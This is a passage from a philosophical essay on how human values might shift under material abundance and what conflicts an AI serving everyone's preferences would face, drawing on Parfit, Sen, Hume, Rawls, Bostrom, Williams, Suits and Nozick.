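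Ghenis suggests that a polarised election year and a move to online surveys may explain the drop, and expects the long trend to continue. It may well continue, but acceptance fell among young and old and among supporters of both parties. A forecast about life under abundance would have to hold despite many such unexpected changes.

Ghenis compares income groups to estimate the effect of abundance itself. In 2024, 67% of the richest quarter accepted same-sex relations, compared with 43% of the poorest quarter. Ghenis treats this 24-point gap as a rough measure of how far values could move as limits ease, but acknowledges that it doesn't show that money causes the difference.

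Suppose it did, and everyone came to answer as the richest quarter do now. The four quarters' figures are 43, 54, 61 and 67%, so the average would rise from about 56 to 67%. That 11-point rise is less than half the 24-point gap between the richest and poorest quarters, and a third of people would still disagree. The average rose slightly more than that between 2010 and 2024, from 42 to about 56%. The poorest quarter in 2024 were about as accepting as the whole country had been in 2010, though they hadn't become rich in between.

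The Swedish lottery results are a further reason for doubt, because differences between income groups in Sweden often failed to predict the effects of winning money. Ghenis's 16 questions also don't cover whether people would keep saving, hurrying or playing safe if they no longer had to. They cover subjects such as prayer, gun permits, abortion and public spending.

Changes in values are easier to predict in countries that modernise later, because the predictions can draw on countries that modernised earlier. *Exploring the Unknown* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2005) used a model of modernisation to predict the values of countries that nobody had yet surveyed, and warned that local history would make some of the predictions wrong. *What can we learn from the empirical social science*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that change is much harder to foresee in the countries that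 modernise first. Environmentalism and sexual liberation now seem natural results of post-war security, but hardly anyone could have predicted them in 1950. Predictions about abundance face the same difficulty, because no country has reached it yet.

### Why today's rich are a poor sample

People who already have enough money are an imperfect guide to how values would change if scarcity eased. Some became rich because of their values, for example by working hard and taking risks, so we can't learn from their values how wealth would change someone who never wanted to do either. Studying lottery winners avoids that problem, but it has other problems that apply to studying anyone who is rich today.

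Rich people still compete for rank. A millionaire who works 70 hours a week may love the work, or may be trying to keep up with a neighbour who works 75. Rich people also live among people in want. They can hire a cook because the cook needs the wages, and they worry about theft, taxes and relatives who ask for loans. Lottery winners' new dislike of wealth taxes only makes sense where a state might tax them and give the money to other people. The rich also still fall ill and die.

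Good study design widens one of these gaps. Golosov and colleagues chose lotteries because a win changes one household's wealth without changing prices or anyone else's circumstances, which isolates the effect of money. But abundance would change everyone's circumstances together. A nurse who wins the lottery and stops working may be lonely on weekdays because her friends are on shift. If nobody had to work, she might enjoy her freedom much more, or she might miss the ward, where nurses would no longer be needed.

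### What one could predict, and how to do better

Adults who become secure will probably change how they use their time quickly, and their moral and political views much less. An AI should therefore expect the nurse to want shorter shifts, but shouldn't assume that she has become more liberal, more trusting or less fond of hard work. It should expect views that serve her financial interests, such as her views on taxes, to change as those interests change.

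We can be far less confident in predictions about her daughter. If Inglehart is right, people who grow up under abundance could differ from their parents more than rich adults differ from poor ones today, and an AI that had learned the parents' values would serve the children badly. If Duch and Taylor are right, the children's values would depend heavily on what they learned at school.

A better study would give security to whole communities rather than scattered individuals. Researchers could pair similar towns, choose one of each pair at random, and guarantee everyone in it an income and medical care for life. They would follow the children into adulthood. To detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, they would need about 1,600 people in each group if people didn't influence their neighbours, and considerably more because they do.

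Researchers would also have to ask questions that separate values from circumstances. One way is to ask everyone to imagine the same limits, such as having two free hours and $50 to last the week, and say what they would give up first. If secure and insecure people gave the same answers, they would probably have the same values and differ only in their circumstances. If their answers diverged over the years, security would have changed people's values too.

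Such a trial would cost billions and take a generation. Researchers could start much sooner by surveying the children of Swedish lottery players. Brännlund and colleagues have already matched more than 90,000 of these children to their parents' prizes, and many are now adults. Most of the prizes were small, but researchers could compare those whose parents won a lot with those from similar families that won little, asking about saving, work and risk instead of voting.

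## Whether all preferences can be satisfied at once

An AI could predict exactly what everyone would want under abundance and still be unable to provide it all, because some wants conflict. Scarcity and danger cause many of these conflicts. A nurse and a colleague have applied for the last place on a course, and a second place would satisfy them both. A smoker wants a cigarette and also wants to avoid dying of cancer, and he could have both if doctors could cure any tumour. We can test whether a conflict comes from scarcity by imagining an unlimited supply of everything machines can make and seeing whether the conflict goes away. Some conflicts would remain, including a few within a single person.

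### Desire-satisfaction theory

Desire-satisfaction theory is the view that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, sets out a simple version that counts only what people want for its own sake. If a nurse wants to switch on the radio just to hear a concert, only her desire to hear the concert counts. Each satisfied desire adds its strength to a total, each unsatisfied one subtracts its strength, and a higher total means a better life.

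Here, a preference is satisfied when what the person wants happens, whether or not she feels satisfied. If the nurse wants a patient to recover, her preference is satisfied when he recovers, even if nobody tells her. But she must still want him to recover when he does. Heathwood includes this condition because people often long for something and lose interest as soon as they get it.

An AI could take this total as its goal, and abundance should make it easy to raise. But some combinations of desires have no consistent total.

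### A desire for one's life to go badly

Bradley (2007), in *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, imagines a man called Epimenides who has only two desires. He wants an apple, with a strength of 5, and doesn't get one. He also wants his life to go badly, with a strength of 10. The theory in question scores a life by adding the strengths of satisfied desires and subtracting the strengths of unsatisfied ones, and a life goes well if its score is positive and badly if it is negative. If the second desire is satisfied, his life scores 10 − 5 = 5, so it goes well and the desire isn't satisfied. If the desire isn't satisfied, his life scores −10 − 5 = −15, so it goes badly and the desire is satisfied. The theory therefore implies that his life goes well if and only if it doesn't.

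An AI with unlimited apples couldn't help him, because with an apple his two possible scores are 15 and −5, which lead to the same contradiction. To remove the contradiction, the AI would have to change his life much more. The paradox arises only when his other desires total between −10 and 10. Above that range, his life would go well even with the second desire frustrated, and below it, his life would go badly even with that desire satisfied.

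Heathwood argues that everyone faces this problem, because a similar contradiction arises without any theory of what makes a life go well. If a man wants most of his desires, weighted by strength, to be frustrated, that desire can also be satisfied only if it is frustrated. Perhaps nobody can really have such a desire. Whatever the solution is, Heathwood expects it to rescue desire-satisfaction theory too.

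Bradley replies that wanting one's life to go badly seems possible, for example for a man who has done terrible things and has a sense of justice. Only someone who already accepts desire-satisfaction theory has any reason to call it impossible. Bradley also considers ignoring all desires about one's own desires, but this would exclude too much. For example, a smoker who wants to be rid of the craving seems better off when it goes.

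Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, avoids the contradiction by letting desires come true to a degree. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in three hours and takes a minute longer has almost got what she wanted. Let the degree run from 1, for complete satisfaction, to −1, for complete frustration. Suppose Epimenides's life can score anything from −40 to 40. His desire for a bad life is completely satisfied at −40 and completely frustrated at 40, and Skow's simplest version draws a straight line between them. If W is his score without the apple, then

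W = −5 + 10 × (−W/40)

The solution is W = −4. His desire for a bad life is satisfied to degree 0.1, which adds 1 point to the −5 for the missing apple. With the apple, he scores 4. The method works whenever the degree of satisfaction changes smoothly with the score. It fails for a desire that switches from complete satisfaction to complete frustration at the exact point where a life stops being bad, so Skow has to say that nobody can have such a desire, which seems a minor drawback.

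For an AI, the contradiction matters less than the conflict between a person's wish for a bad life and their other desires. Few people have such a wish, and under abundance their other satisfied desires might easily outweigh it, so their lives would go well despite the wish. The AI could grant it only by ruining everything else they wanted. An AI may face a milder version of this conflict with someone who wants her own effort to matter.

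People's preferences can also run in a circle. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Free pizza doesn't help, because whichever slice they have, they would prefer another. An AI could ask what they would pick from all three at once, or let them choose and only make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. Both are sensible ways to help, but they don't satisfy all three preferences.

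### Satisfying wants by changing them

An AI that could change people's wants could also raise the total by giving the nurse new wants that are very easy to satisfy.

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) describes an offer of this kind, in which someone proposes to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and you will always have plenty of the drug. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. You would rather not be addicted, but this preference is weaker than the morning desire. If the morning desire has strength 8 and the preference not to be addicted has strength 2, you gain 6 points a day, or about 110,000 over fifty years. A theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that the addiction is very good for you.

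Parfit finds this implausible. One repair would be to ignore any desire that people would prefer not to have. But someone in agony wants the pain to stop and would prefer not to have that desire, so the repaired theory absurdly implies that the pain isn't bad for her.

Parfit suggests asking instead which life people would prefer as a whole, or which long stretch of a life. You would prefer a life without the drug whether or not you were addicted, so the addiction doesn't benefit you. He also compares fifty excellent years with an endless life that is barely worth living. If an excellent year is worth 1,000 points and a drab one is worth 1, the drab life has the higher total after 50,000 years. Most people would probably still choose the fifty years. The difference between adding up years and judging a life as a whole hardly matters while everybody dies by about a hundred, but it could matter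 a great deal to an AI able to keep people alive indefinitely.

Judging lives as a whole works less well if the AI can change those judgements too. Parfit considers someone who could spend an evening at a party or at home reading *King Lear*, and who would be glad of either choice afterwards. He thinks the better evening is the one she would be more glad of. Suppose the nurse prefers her present life by 6 points to one spent staring at a wall, but an AI could make her prefer the wall by 60. Parfit's comparison would then favour the wall. It gave the right answer about the drug only because the drug didn't change people's opinion of addiction.

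Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, offers another reply. People can want something in the sense that they are disposed to choose it, or in the sense that it genuinely attracts them. An addict who takes a drug every morning without enthusiasm wants it only in the first sense, and Heathwood thinks only the second sense matters to how well a life goes. If the drug did appeal to the addict and had no bad effects, Heathwood would count it as a benefit, like a new hobby.

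This distinction complicates training AI on choices. In another of Heathwood's cases, you long for the last slice of pizza but tell a friend that you couldn't eat another thing. Your choice shows what you were prepared to do, but not what attracted you. A second pizza would end the conflict, but an AI that had learned from your choice might not offer you any. Heathwood concedes that attraction is harder to measure than choice.

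The distinction also doesn't rule out the wall, since the AI could make the nurse genuinely love it. In an earlier paper, Heathwood considers someone who buys a gadget because of a late-night advertisement and stays pleased with it. Heathwood says the gadget makes this person better off, however the desire arose. That seems right for a gadget, but by the same reasoning the nurse would be well off in front of her wall. Heathwood could add that her life lacked achievement or dignity, but an AI that cared only about her welfare would still have no reason to leave her wants alone.

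One safeguard would be to let an AI change people's wants only in ways they had agreed to beforehand. This would protect the nurse from the wall, but she might also refuse some changes she would have been right to welcome, because it is hard to see the appeal of something before learning to enjoy it.

### Positional goods

Even if everybody's wants were consistent and their own, they could still conflict with other people's. In his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, the economist Fred Hirsch argued that economic growth can give everyone more food and clothes, but not more of what depends on being ahead of others, which he called "positional goods." One person in a crowd can see better by standing on tiptoe, but if everybody does it, they are all less comfortable and see no better than before.

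Not everyone can have a high rank, however rich they all are. If a hundred people are ranked from 1 to 100, their ranks always add up to 5,050, so when one person moves up ten places, the others must move down ten places between them. If all hundred want to be in the top ten, ninety will be disappointed.

People can reduce the disappointment by competing at different things. With a hundred pursuits, a hundred people could each be the best at one. This would satisfy people who just want to excel at something, but not two cellists who both want to be the best in the world. Being the best at something might also feel hollow if nobody else does it.

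An AI could instead put each cellist in a convincing simulation in which she came first. She would wrongly believe that she had what she wanted. Parfit points out that if someone strongly wants not to be deceived, deception can make her life worse even if she never discovers it. The AI could also take away the cellists' desire to be first, which is the same kind of solution as the wall.

Nobody knows how much people would care about rank under abundance. Today rank helps them get money, partners and safety, and some might lose interest in it if it brought them nothing else.

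### Sen's liberal paradox

Being first is scarce in a sense, since only one person can manage it, but the economist Amartya Sen found a conflict that doesn't depend on any kind of shortage. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), he proved that no method of combining people's preferences can meet two modest requirements whatever those preferences are. The first, the Pareto principle, is that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too. The second is a minimum of personal freedom, which means that at least two people each have some private matter on which their own preference decides.

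Sen's example involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives their full preferences. Prude would most like nobody to read the book. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to have to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

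The proof takes three steps:

- Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business, and he prefers that nobody does.
- Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's business, and he prefers to read it.
- Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle society must prefer this too.

Society therefore prefers nobody reading the book to Prude reading it, Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, and Lewd reading it to nobody reading it. These preferences run in a circle, like the ones about pizza toppings, so whatever happens, society would prefer something else.

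To test whether the problem comes from having only one copy, suppose each man can have as many free copies as he likes. Prude loses 1 point if he reads the book and 2 if Lewd does. Lewd gains 1 point if he reads it and 2 if Prude does. These numbers fit the preferences above and also cover the case where both men read it.

| Who reads the book | Prude's points | Lewd's points |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
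| Only Prude | −1 | 2 |
| Only Lewd | −2 | 1 |
| Both | −3 | 3 |

If each man decides for himself, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. Both would be a point better off if Prude read it and Lewd didn't. But then Prude would want to put his copy down, and Lewd would want to pick one up. A million more copies would change nothing, because each man cares most about what the other reads.

An AI could leave Prude and Lewd alone, although both would prefer a different outcome. Or it could bring about the outcome they both prefer by making Prude read a book he hates and keeping it from Lewd, who likes it. Leaving them alone seems better, but it means accepting that an AI shouldn't always bring about what everyone prefers.

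According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that individual rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle when each person describes the same events in their own terms. Some theorists had hoped that allowing such descriptions might ease the problem.

### People who want to hurt others

Hostility causes worse problems than the meddling of Prude and Lewd, and it can even reproduce Epimenides's paradox between two people. Skow describes a case in which A's only desire is for B to be well off, while B's only desire is for A to be badly off. If A is well off, B must be well off, which means A is badly off. If A is badly off, B has what he wants and is well off, which means A is well off. Skow's degrees allow a consistent answer, with both at zero, but neither gets what they want.

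Hostility is more dangerous in the parliamentary version of coherent extrapolated volition, where delegates bargain as if, without a deal, one of them would be picked at random to decide everything. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives too much power to people who want others hurt. Yudkowsky explains the objection on Arbital with an example in which 1% of people genuinely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good.

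Let heaven be worth 1 to an ordinary person, hell −100, and an empty future 0. Without a deal, she has at best a 99% chance of heaven and a 1% chance of hell, so her prospects are worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

An empty future is slightly better than that. The hostile 1% can therefore demand all the world's resources in return for not hurting anyone, and her delegate will agree. If they could imagine a hell ten times worse, her prospects would fall to −9.01, and her delegate would accept a guaranteed outcome of −9 instead. So the more harm people want to do, the more others will concede. Refusing to give in to threats wouldn't help, because these people aren't bluffing.

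Greater wealth would make this worse, since there would be more resources with which to build a hell. There may be a limit to how bad anything can be for a person, but even if hell were only 50 times as bad as heaven is good, her prospects would be worth 0.49, and the hostile 1% could still take about half of everything. Perhaps hardly anyone would still want to hurt others after careful reflection, but relying on that is risky.

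When Yudkowsky conceded the point, he rejected a random choice of dictator as the starting point for bargaining. He added that anyone who could miss the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to build such an AI. According to the same Arbital page, a parliament had seemed attractive because he hoped it would let a few people who strongly opposed cruelty to animals prevent it, since most people would gain little from such cruelty once they had a superintelligent AI. But rules that let a small group win because it cares so much can also help people who love cruelty.

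### Leaving some preferences out

The most direct remedy is to ignore hostile preferences. The economist John Harsanyi, who wanted society to maximise the satisfaction of people's preferences, excluded clearly antisocial ones, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. If an AI did the same, people who wanted a hell for everyone else would get nothing in return for giving it up.

Sadists would then not get what they want, which may be a real loss to them. Heathwood discusses a terrorist who delights in the suffering of children, and argues that the man is well off and that this is partly why the case outrages us. An AI that ignored his wishes would make his life worse to protect other people. That is plainly the right choice, but it means that satisfying preferences can't be the AI's only aim.

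Hostile preferences are also hard to identify. A vote to close a nightclub may come from spite or from lack of sleep, and preference data doesn't record which. If the nurse is angry that a colleague earns more for the same work, she may be envious, or she may be right that it's unfair. People who believe that unbelievers deserve eternal punishment may feel no malice and think of it as justice, so a rule against "clearly" antisocial preferences might not exclude their preference for that punishment.

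The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a fair count of preferences should include what people want for themselves and leave out what they want other people to have or do. Otherwise some people count more than once. Suppose Ann wants a jazz band in the park, and six friends who won't be there want it too, because they like Ann. Her taste in music then counts seven times, while an unpopular neighbour's counts once.

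Dworkin's rule solves Sen's paradox because it leaves Prude's wish not to read the book and Lewd's wish to read it, and both can be satisfied. The rule also removes any wish to punish unbelievers, whatever the motive.

But the rule excludes kind preferences along with cruel ones. The nurse's hopes for her daughter would not count, nor would the wishes of Yudkowsky's animal lovers, which are entirely about others. If the AI didn't count the animals' own interests either, nothing would protect them. Heathwood objects to a similar restriction on which desires affect a person's welfare, because a fan who most wants her team to win is surely better off when it does. It can also be hard to separate preferences about one's own life from preferences about others. Parfit's example is a parent in exile who wants to have raised his children well. If their lives go badly because of his mistakes, he has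 failed at something he cared about in his own life, even if he never finds out.

Cederborg has suggested a rule between these two. A preference about Steve would count only if it showed concern for Steve's wellbeing or if Steve agreed that it should count. This would keep the nurse's hopes for her daughter and discard the torturer's plans for his victims.

The hard cases involve concern that nobody asked for. Prude may sincerely believe that the novel would corrupt Lewd, and somebody would have to decide whether to treat that as concern for Lewd's wellbeing. Many preferences also involve more than one party. A wish to ban bullfighting shows concern for bulls, but it is also about what bullfighters may do, and they wouldn't agree to a ban.

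### Separate worlds

With enough land and energy, people who disagree could live apart. Prude's world could ban the novel while Lewd's taught it in schools. This would settle many quarrels about noise, dress, worship and raising children without anyone having to judge which preferences were acceptable.

It wouldn't help with preferences about what other people do elsewhere. Prude loses 2 points if Lewd reads the book, whether Lewd is next door or in another galaxy. The AI could keep the news from Prude, but that would spare him the distress without satisfying his preference. People who want every unbeliever punished wouldn't be satisfied with a world without unbelievers.

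Living apart also separates some people who want to live together. If the nurse wants a quiet village, her sister wants a noisy city, and each wants the other next door, no number of new worlds would satisfy them both.

Children raise another difficulty because they don't choose the world they are born into. They would need a right to leave, but some communities would very much want to keep them. Somebody with power over every world would have to protect that right, so the worlds could not be completely separate.

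### Bargaining under abundance

Prude and Lewd could also make a deal in which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. Each would gain a point compared with deciding for himself. But each would be tempted to cheat, so someone would have to search Lewd's house for copies and watch Prude read. An AI might be very good at this monitoring, which would make the deal much less appealing to many people.

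The outcome of any bargain also depends on what happens if people fail to agree. Letting a randomly chosen person decide would give too much power to the cruel. Starting from the world as it is and allowing only changes that nobody objects to would give everyone a veto. Someone who found it intolerable for unbelievers to go unpunished could block every future that spared them, and the unbelievers would block the rest. A better starting point would be a world in which nobody may harm anyone else, but people would have to agree on what counts as harm before they began bargaining. This raises the same questions as deciding which preferences to leave out.

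Abundance makes some conflicts harder to settle, because people often settle them today by paying each other. Suppose the nurse and her sister both want the ring their mother wore. Today, one might take the ring and the other the savings. If they already had everything money could buy, the savings would be worthless as compensation. A perfect copy of the ring wouldn't help either, since both want the original.

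The sisters would have to trade things that were still scarce, such as their mother's letters or a promise to spend every winter together. They could also take turns wearing the ring, though neither would then have quite what she wanted. So abundance might lead to far fewer conflicts, but those that remained could be harder to settle.

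## Which values lose their point when nothing is scarce or dangerous

Some conflicts that would outlast scarcity are between one person's own desires. Suppose a nurse wants her patients to recover and also wants to be someone who helps them recover. An AI that cured everybody overnight would give her the recoveries she wants but leave her no patients to help. If other values depend on need in the same way, an AI that removes the need will also remove part of what people valued, even if it has learned those values perfectly.

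### Hume and Rawls on justice

In *Of Justice*, a chapter of his second *Enquiry* (1751), David Hume imagines that nature gives everyone whatever they could wish for without any work. People would spend their days on music, poetry, conversation and friendship. Nobody would have invented property, because anyone who lost something could take another just as good. Justice, by which Hume mainly means respect for property and promises, would be an "idle ceremonial".

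Hume points out that nobody claims to own the air, and that people might own water but not land in a country where water was scarcer than land. Property rules lose their point in extreme want as well as in extreme plenty. After a shipwreck, nobody blames a survivor for grabbing whatever will keep him afloat, whoever owns it. Property rules are useful only between these extremes, where people can live decently if they cooperate but can't all have everything they want.

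The argument works for bread, but not for the ring that both sisters want, because neither would accept a replacement. It also assumes that nature supplies the goods. Machines have owners, and if those owners stopped feeding the nurse, her right to a share would matter enormously. Hume's theory would do little to protect that right, since he held that we would owe gentle treatment, but not justice, to creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment. Natural abundance can also end. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* notes that fresh air and clean water raised no questions of fair shares before the Industrial Revolution, though they do now.

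John Rawls took up Hume's idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the conditions that make cooperation both possible and necessary the "circumstances of justice". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* divides them into objective and subjective circumstances. The objective ones include moderate scarcity and roughly equal strength. The subjective ones include people's differing plans, their greater concern for those close to them, and the limits of human knowledge and judgement. Because of those limits, people will disagree about religion, philosophy and morality however altruistic they are.

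If nothing were scarce, rules about who owns food would lose their point, but people would still disagree and would still need rules about freedom of conscience and political power. An AI that had learned about fairness mainly from disputes over money would then know less about the kinds of fairness that still mattered.

### Courage, thrift and kindness

Rawls compared justice with physical courage, which people have no occasion to use when they face no physical danger. But a virtue may still be worth something when there is no occasion to use it. Estlund (2016), in *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?*, separates the conditions in which people need rules of justice from those in which the standard of justice applies. Suppose a law requiring everyone to drive on the left lapses, and people keep left anyway. They no longer need the law, but the standard still applies to their driving. Similarly,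 people who settled their conflicts fairly out of habit would need no rules and would still be just. Estlund concedes that the standard of justice would not apply if nothing ever brought people into conflict.

Courage is a harder case, because abundance might remove every occasion for it. Suppose two mothers live long, safe lives in which no house ever burns. One would have run into a burning house to save her child, and the other would have fled. Most people would probably still say that the first was the better mother. Occasions for courage might also return. If the machines had a 0.1% chance of failing in any year, the chance of at least one failure in a 400-year life would be 33%.

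A trait that nobody uses is hard to keep. People become brave by acting despite their fear, and someone who grows up without danger might never face anything worse than forgetting her lines in a play. Preserving courage would take either real danger or some imitation of it.

Thrift has less value when there is no need for it. We admire a poor mother who saves by going without so that her daughter won't have to. If they had plenty, only her concern for her daughter would still have a point.

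Hume expected every virtue except justice to increase tenfold in a world of plenty. That is plausible for friendship, but much kindness is a response to hunger, illness or grief. Nobody who values such kindness can consistently want people to stay hungry so that she can feed them. If a nurse were sorry that a new drug had cured her whole ward, we would suspect that she had never cared much about the patients. But she could be delighted for them and still miss the work, and there seems to be nothing wrong with that.

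### A world that needs nothing from people

*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) gives the fullest account of what people might miss. Bostrom supposes that superintelligent AI arrives safely, that people govern it well, and that the world becomes "post-instrumental", meaning human effort serves no practical purpose. He compares people in such a world to a greyhound that catches the mechanical lure it was chasing and may have no use for it.

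Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* distinguishes shallow redundancy, the loss of paid work, from deep redundancy, the loss of practical reasons to do almost anything, even for one's own benefit. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, gives two of Bostrom's examples of deep redundancy. Tiny robots could exercise people's bodies while they slept, and an AI could edit new knowledge straight into their brains, so nobody would need to train or study.

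Bostrom thinks a culture of leisure could make up for the loss of jobs, if schools taught people to enjoy hobbies, art, nature and conversation. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* offers eighteenth-century aristocrats as a precedent, since they were rich and did not work for pay or look to work for meaning. The precedent is imperfect because these aristocrats still had something to gain from their efforts. The article says they used their connections to get land and lucrative posts at court.

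Bostrom worries more about deep redundancy. In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), he compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. Without rent to pay or teeth to brush, people might turn into contented "pleasure blobs".

He then asks what could still fill a life. He starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly, and adds richer experiences, such as contemplating beauty or understanding a difficult truth. People could also adopt artificial purposes to have something to pursue, as golfers do. Other purposes would come from other people. If a friend wants you to do something yourself, no machine can do it for you. The same is true of many traditions, since robots performing a family's rituals would not be keeping up the family's tradition.

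Bostrom also expects that once urgent concerns are gone, people will notice what he calls "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which are there all day but invisible until the sun goes down. If he is right, existing preference data misses these values because the people who produced it were busy with more urgent concerns, and collecting more of the same data won't help. However, his evidence is mainly introspective, and nobody has yet lived in a world without scarcity and danger.

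Some philosophers doubt that any of this would make a life meaningful. Hammerton explains that on Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value, which redundant people could not do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but points out that Bostrom doesn't defend it against rival theories or say how much pleasure it would take to outweigh a loss of meaning.

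### Raising a daughter at each stage

Today the nurse sees her daughter between shifts and worries about the price of shoes. When goods become free, she stops worrying about prices but still works shifts. When machines take over nursing as well, she can spend all day with her daughter. So far abundance has only helped, because each stage has removed something that kept them apart.

In a post-instrumental world, an AI could also be better than parents at bringing up children. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* quotes Bostrom's suggestion that you might be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". Suppose an hour with the AI is worth 8 points to a girl and an hour with her mother is worth 7. If she reads with her mother for two hours every evening instead of with the AI, she ends up 2 points worse off each day.

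The sum changes if the girl cares that the person reading is her mother. If that adds 2 points an hour, an hour with her mother is worth 9, more than an hour with the AI. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom says that if a robot secretly replaced a parent and nobody could tell the difference, you might still think something had been lost, because there is value in continuing a relationship between two particular people. On this view, the 2 points don't depend on what the girl feels or knows.

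Bostrom's last stage is a "plastic" world, where technology can redesign human nature. An AI could make the nurse as skilled a parent as any machine, so that an hour with her was worth 10 points to her daughter. Or it could transfer the daughter's attachment to the machine, so that an hour with the machine was worth 10 points and an hour with her mother 7. Both changes produce the same score for the child, so the AI can't use the score to choose between them. Someone has to decide which relationship ought to exist, and the obvious people to ask are the mother and daughter, who already have one.

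### Whether a very long life would become boring

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in his 1973 essay on the Makropulos case that scarcity of time also gives some things their value. Elina Makropulos is a character in a play by Karel Čapek, and an elixir has kept her at age 42 for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened to her, and she is bored, cold and indifferent. She stops taking the elixir and dies.

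Williams distinguished desires that assume you will be alive, such as wanting a comfortable bed, from desires that give you a reason to be alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. He called the second kind categorical. He thought a person whose character stayed the same would run out of categorical desires in an endless life. If her character changed enough to supply new ones, it was unclear why she should care about surviving as that later person.

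Over a long enough life, small renewable pleasures can outweigh great ones that run out. Bostrom's example, which Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, is tea. A reader may get everything she can out of Shakespeare in a few decades, but her 162,330th cup of tea, on her two-hundredth birthday, may be as good as one she drank a century before. If a profound discovery is worth 10,000 cups of tea and a person can make only a hundred such discoveries, two cups a day will match their total value in about 1,370 years.

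That doesn't fully meet Williams's objection, since hardly anybody stays alive for the sake of tea. People want tea on the assumption that they will be alive. Bostrom's remarks about discovery come closer to answering the objection. He suggests to Bi that people with very long lives might not want all the answers at once, and might save some mysteries like bottles of a rare champagne. An AI that answered every question as soon as it could would leave them no mysteries to save.

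The other half of Williams's dilemma may also be less serious than he thought. Peter McCluskey, in Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), expects to feel very differently about purpose after a few million years, and doesn't seem alarmed by it. People already change a lot between the ages of 10 and 70 without regarding it as a kind of death. We should worry instead about changes that are sudden or that the person would have refused.

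### Obstacles that people choose

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole. She uses a club because the rules forbid the easier way, and she accepts the rules because they make golf possible. Suits thought that in a utopia where machines supplied everything, people would have nothing left to do but play games. Even carpentry would become a game, because the carpenter could get a house just by asking.

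An activity can survive the loss of its practical purpose. Computers have played chess better than any human for decades, and millions of people still play it. But Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, partly because, he said, machines had become unbeatable. Players who love the game seem to cope better than those who need to be the best at it.

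Alexander is less sure about sport. If scientists could predict exactly how much anyone would lift after a year of perfect training, the result of a weightlifting contest would depend on who missed the fewest sessions. If athletes had artificial bodies, the richest might buy the best one. People could ban forecasts and enhancements, but they would first have to agree on what counts as an unfair advantage.

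A player can also stop whenever she likes, but so can a marathon runner, and nobody thinks less of a runner who finishes because she could have quit. If anything, being free to quit makes finishing more impressive, because only her own resolve kept her going.

Some people want the stakes to be real. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where no machine would rescue anyone, so a climber who fell would die. Alexander asks what should happen if she lies in a crevasse shouting that she has changed her mind. If an AI saves her, the danger was never real, and future climbers will know it. If it leaves her there, it lets someone who is begging for help die because of a promise she made when she was safe. Smaller stakes would avoid the worst of this problem. A woodcarver could agree that no machine would ever repair her mistakes, and one slip of the chisel would then ruin a year's work but do no other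 harm.

But even a deadly mountain would not make her climb necessary, because nobody at the top is waiting for medicine. Chosen obstacles can supply difficulty, suspense and risk, but they can't make other people depend on the result. Suits seems to have taken this problem seriously. At the end of his book, the Grasshopper foresees people deciding that a life of nothing but games isn't worth living, and persuading themselves that houses built by hand are better than the ones machines make. *Work, Play, Reality*, written by a group of philosophers for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, also doubts that achievement in games could replace achievement in work.

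Friends could try to create a need on purpose. In one scheme Alexander takes from the book, Ann pledges to be miserable unless Ben climbs Everest, so that his climb does some good. Alexander calls such solutions a little gimmicky. They are also fragile, because an AI that cared about Ann would offer to cure her misery, and Ben would then no longer need to climb.

### The experience machine

If people cared only about how their lives felt, an AI could solve this problem by making them feel needed. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank, unaware that it wasn't real. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in because we want to do things, not just feel as if we had done them. He thought we also want to be a certain kind of person, such as a brave or kind one,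 and someone in a tank is neither.

Nozick did not test his prediction. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published a study of the reverse question, asking 72 American students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and to say whether they would want to leave. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54% wanted to leave. The figure was 13% among students told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and 50% among those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If the three groups were the same size, the difference between 54% and 50% is one student.

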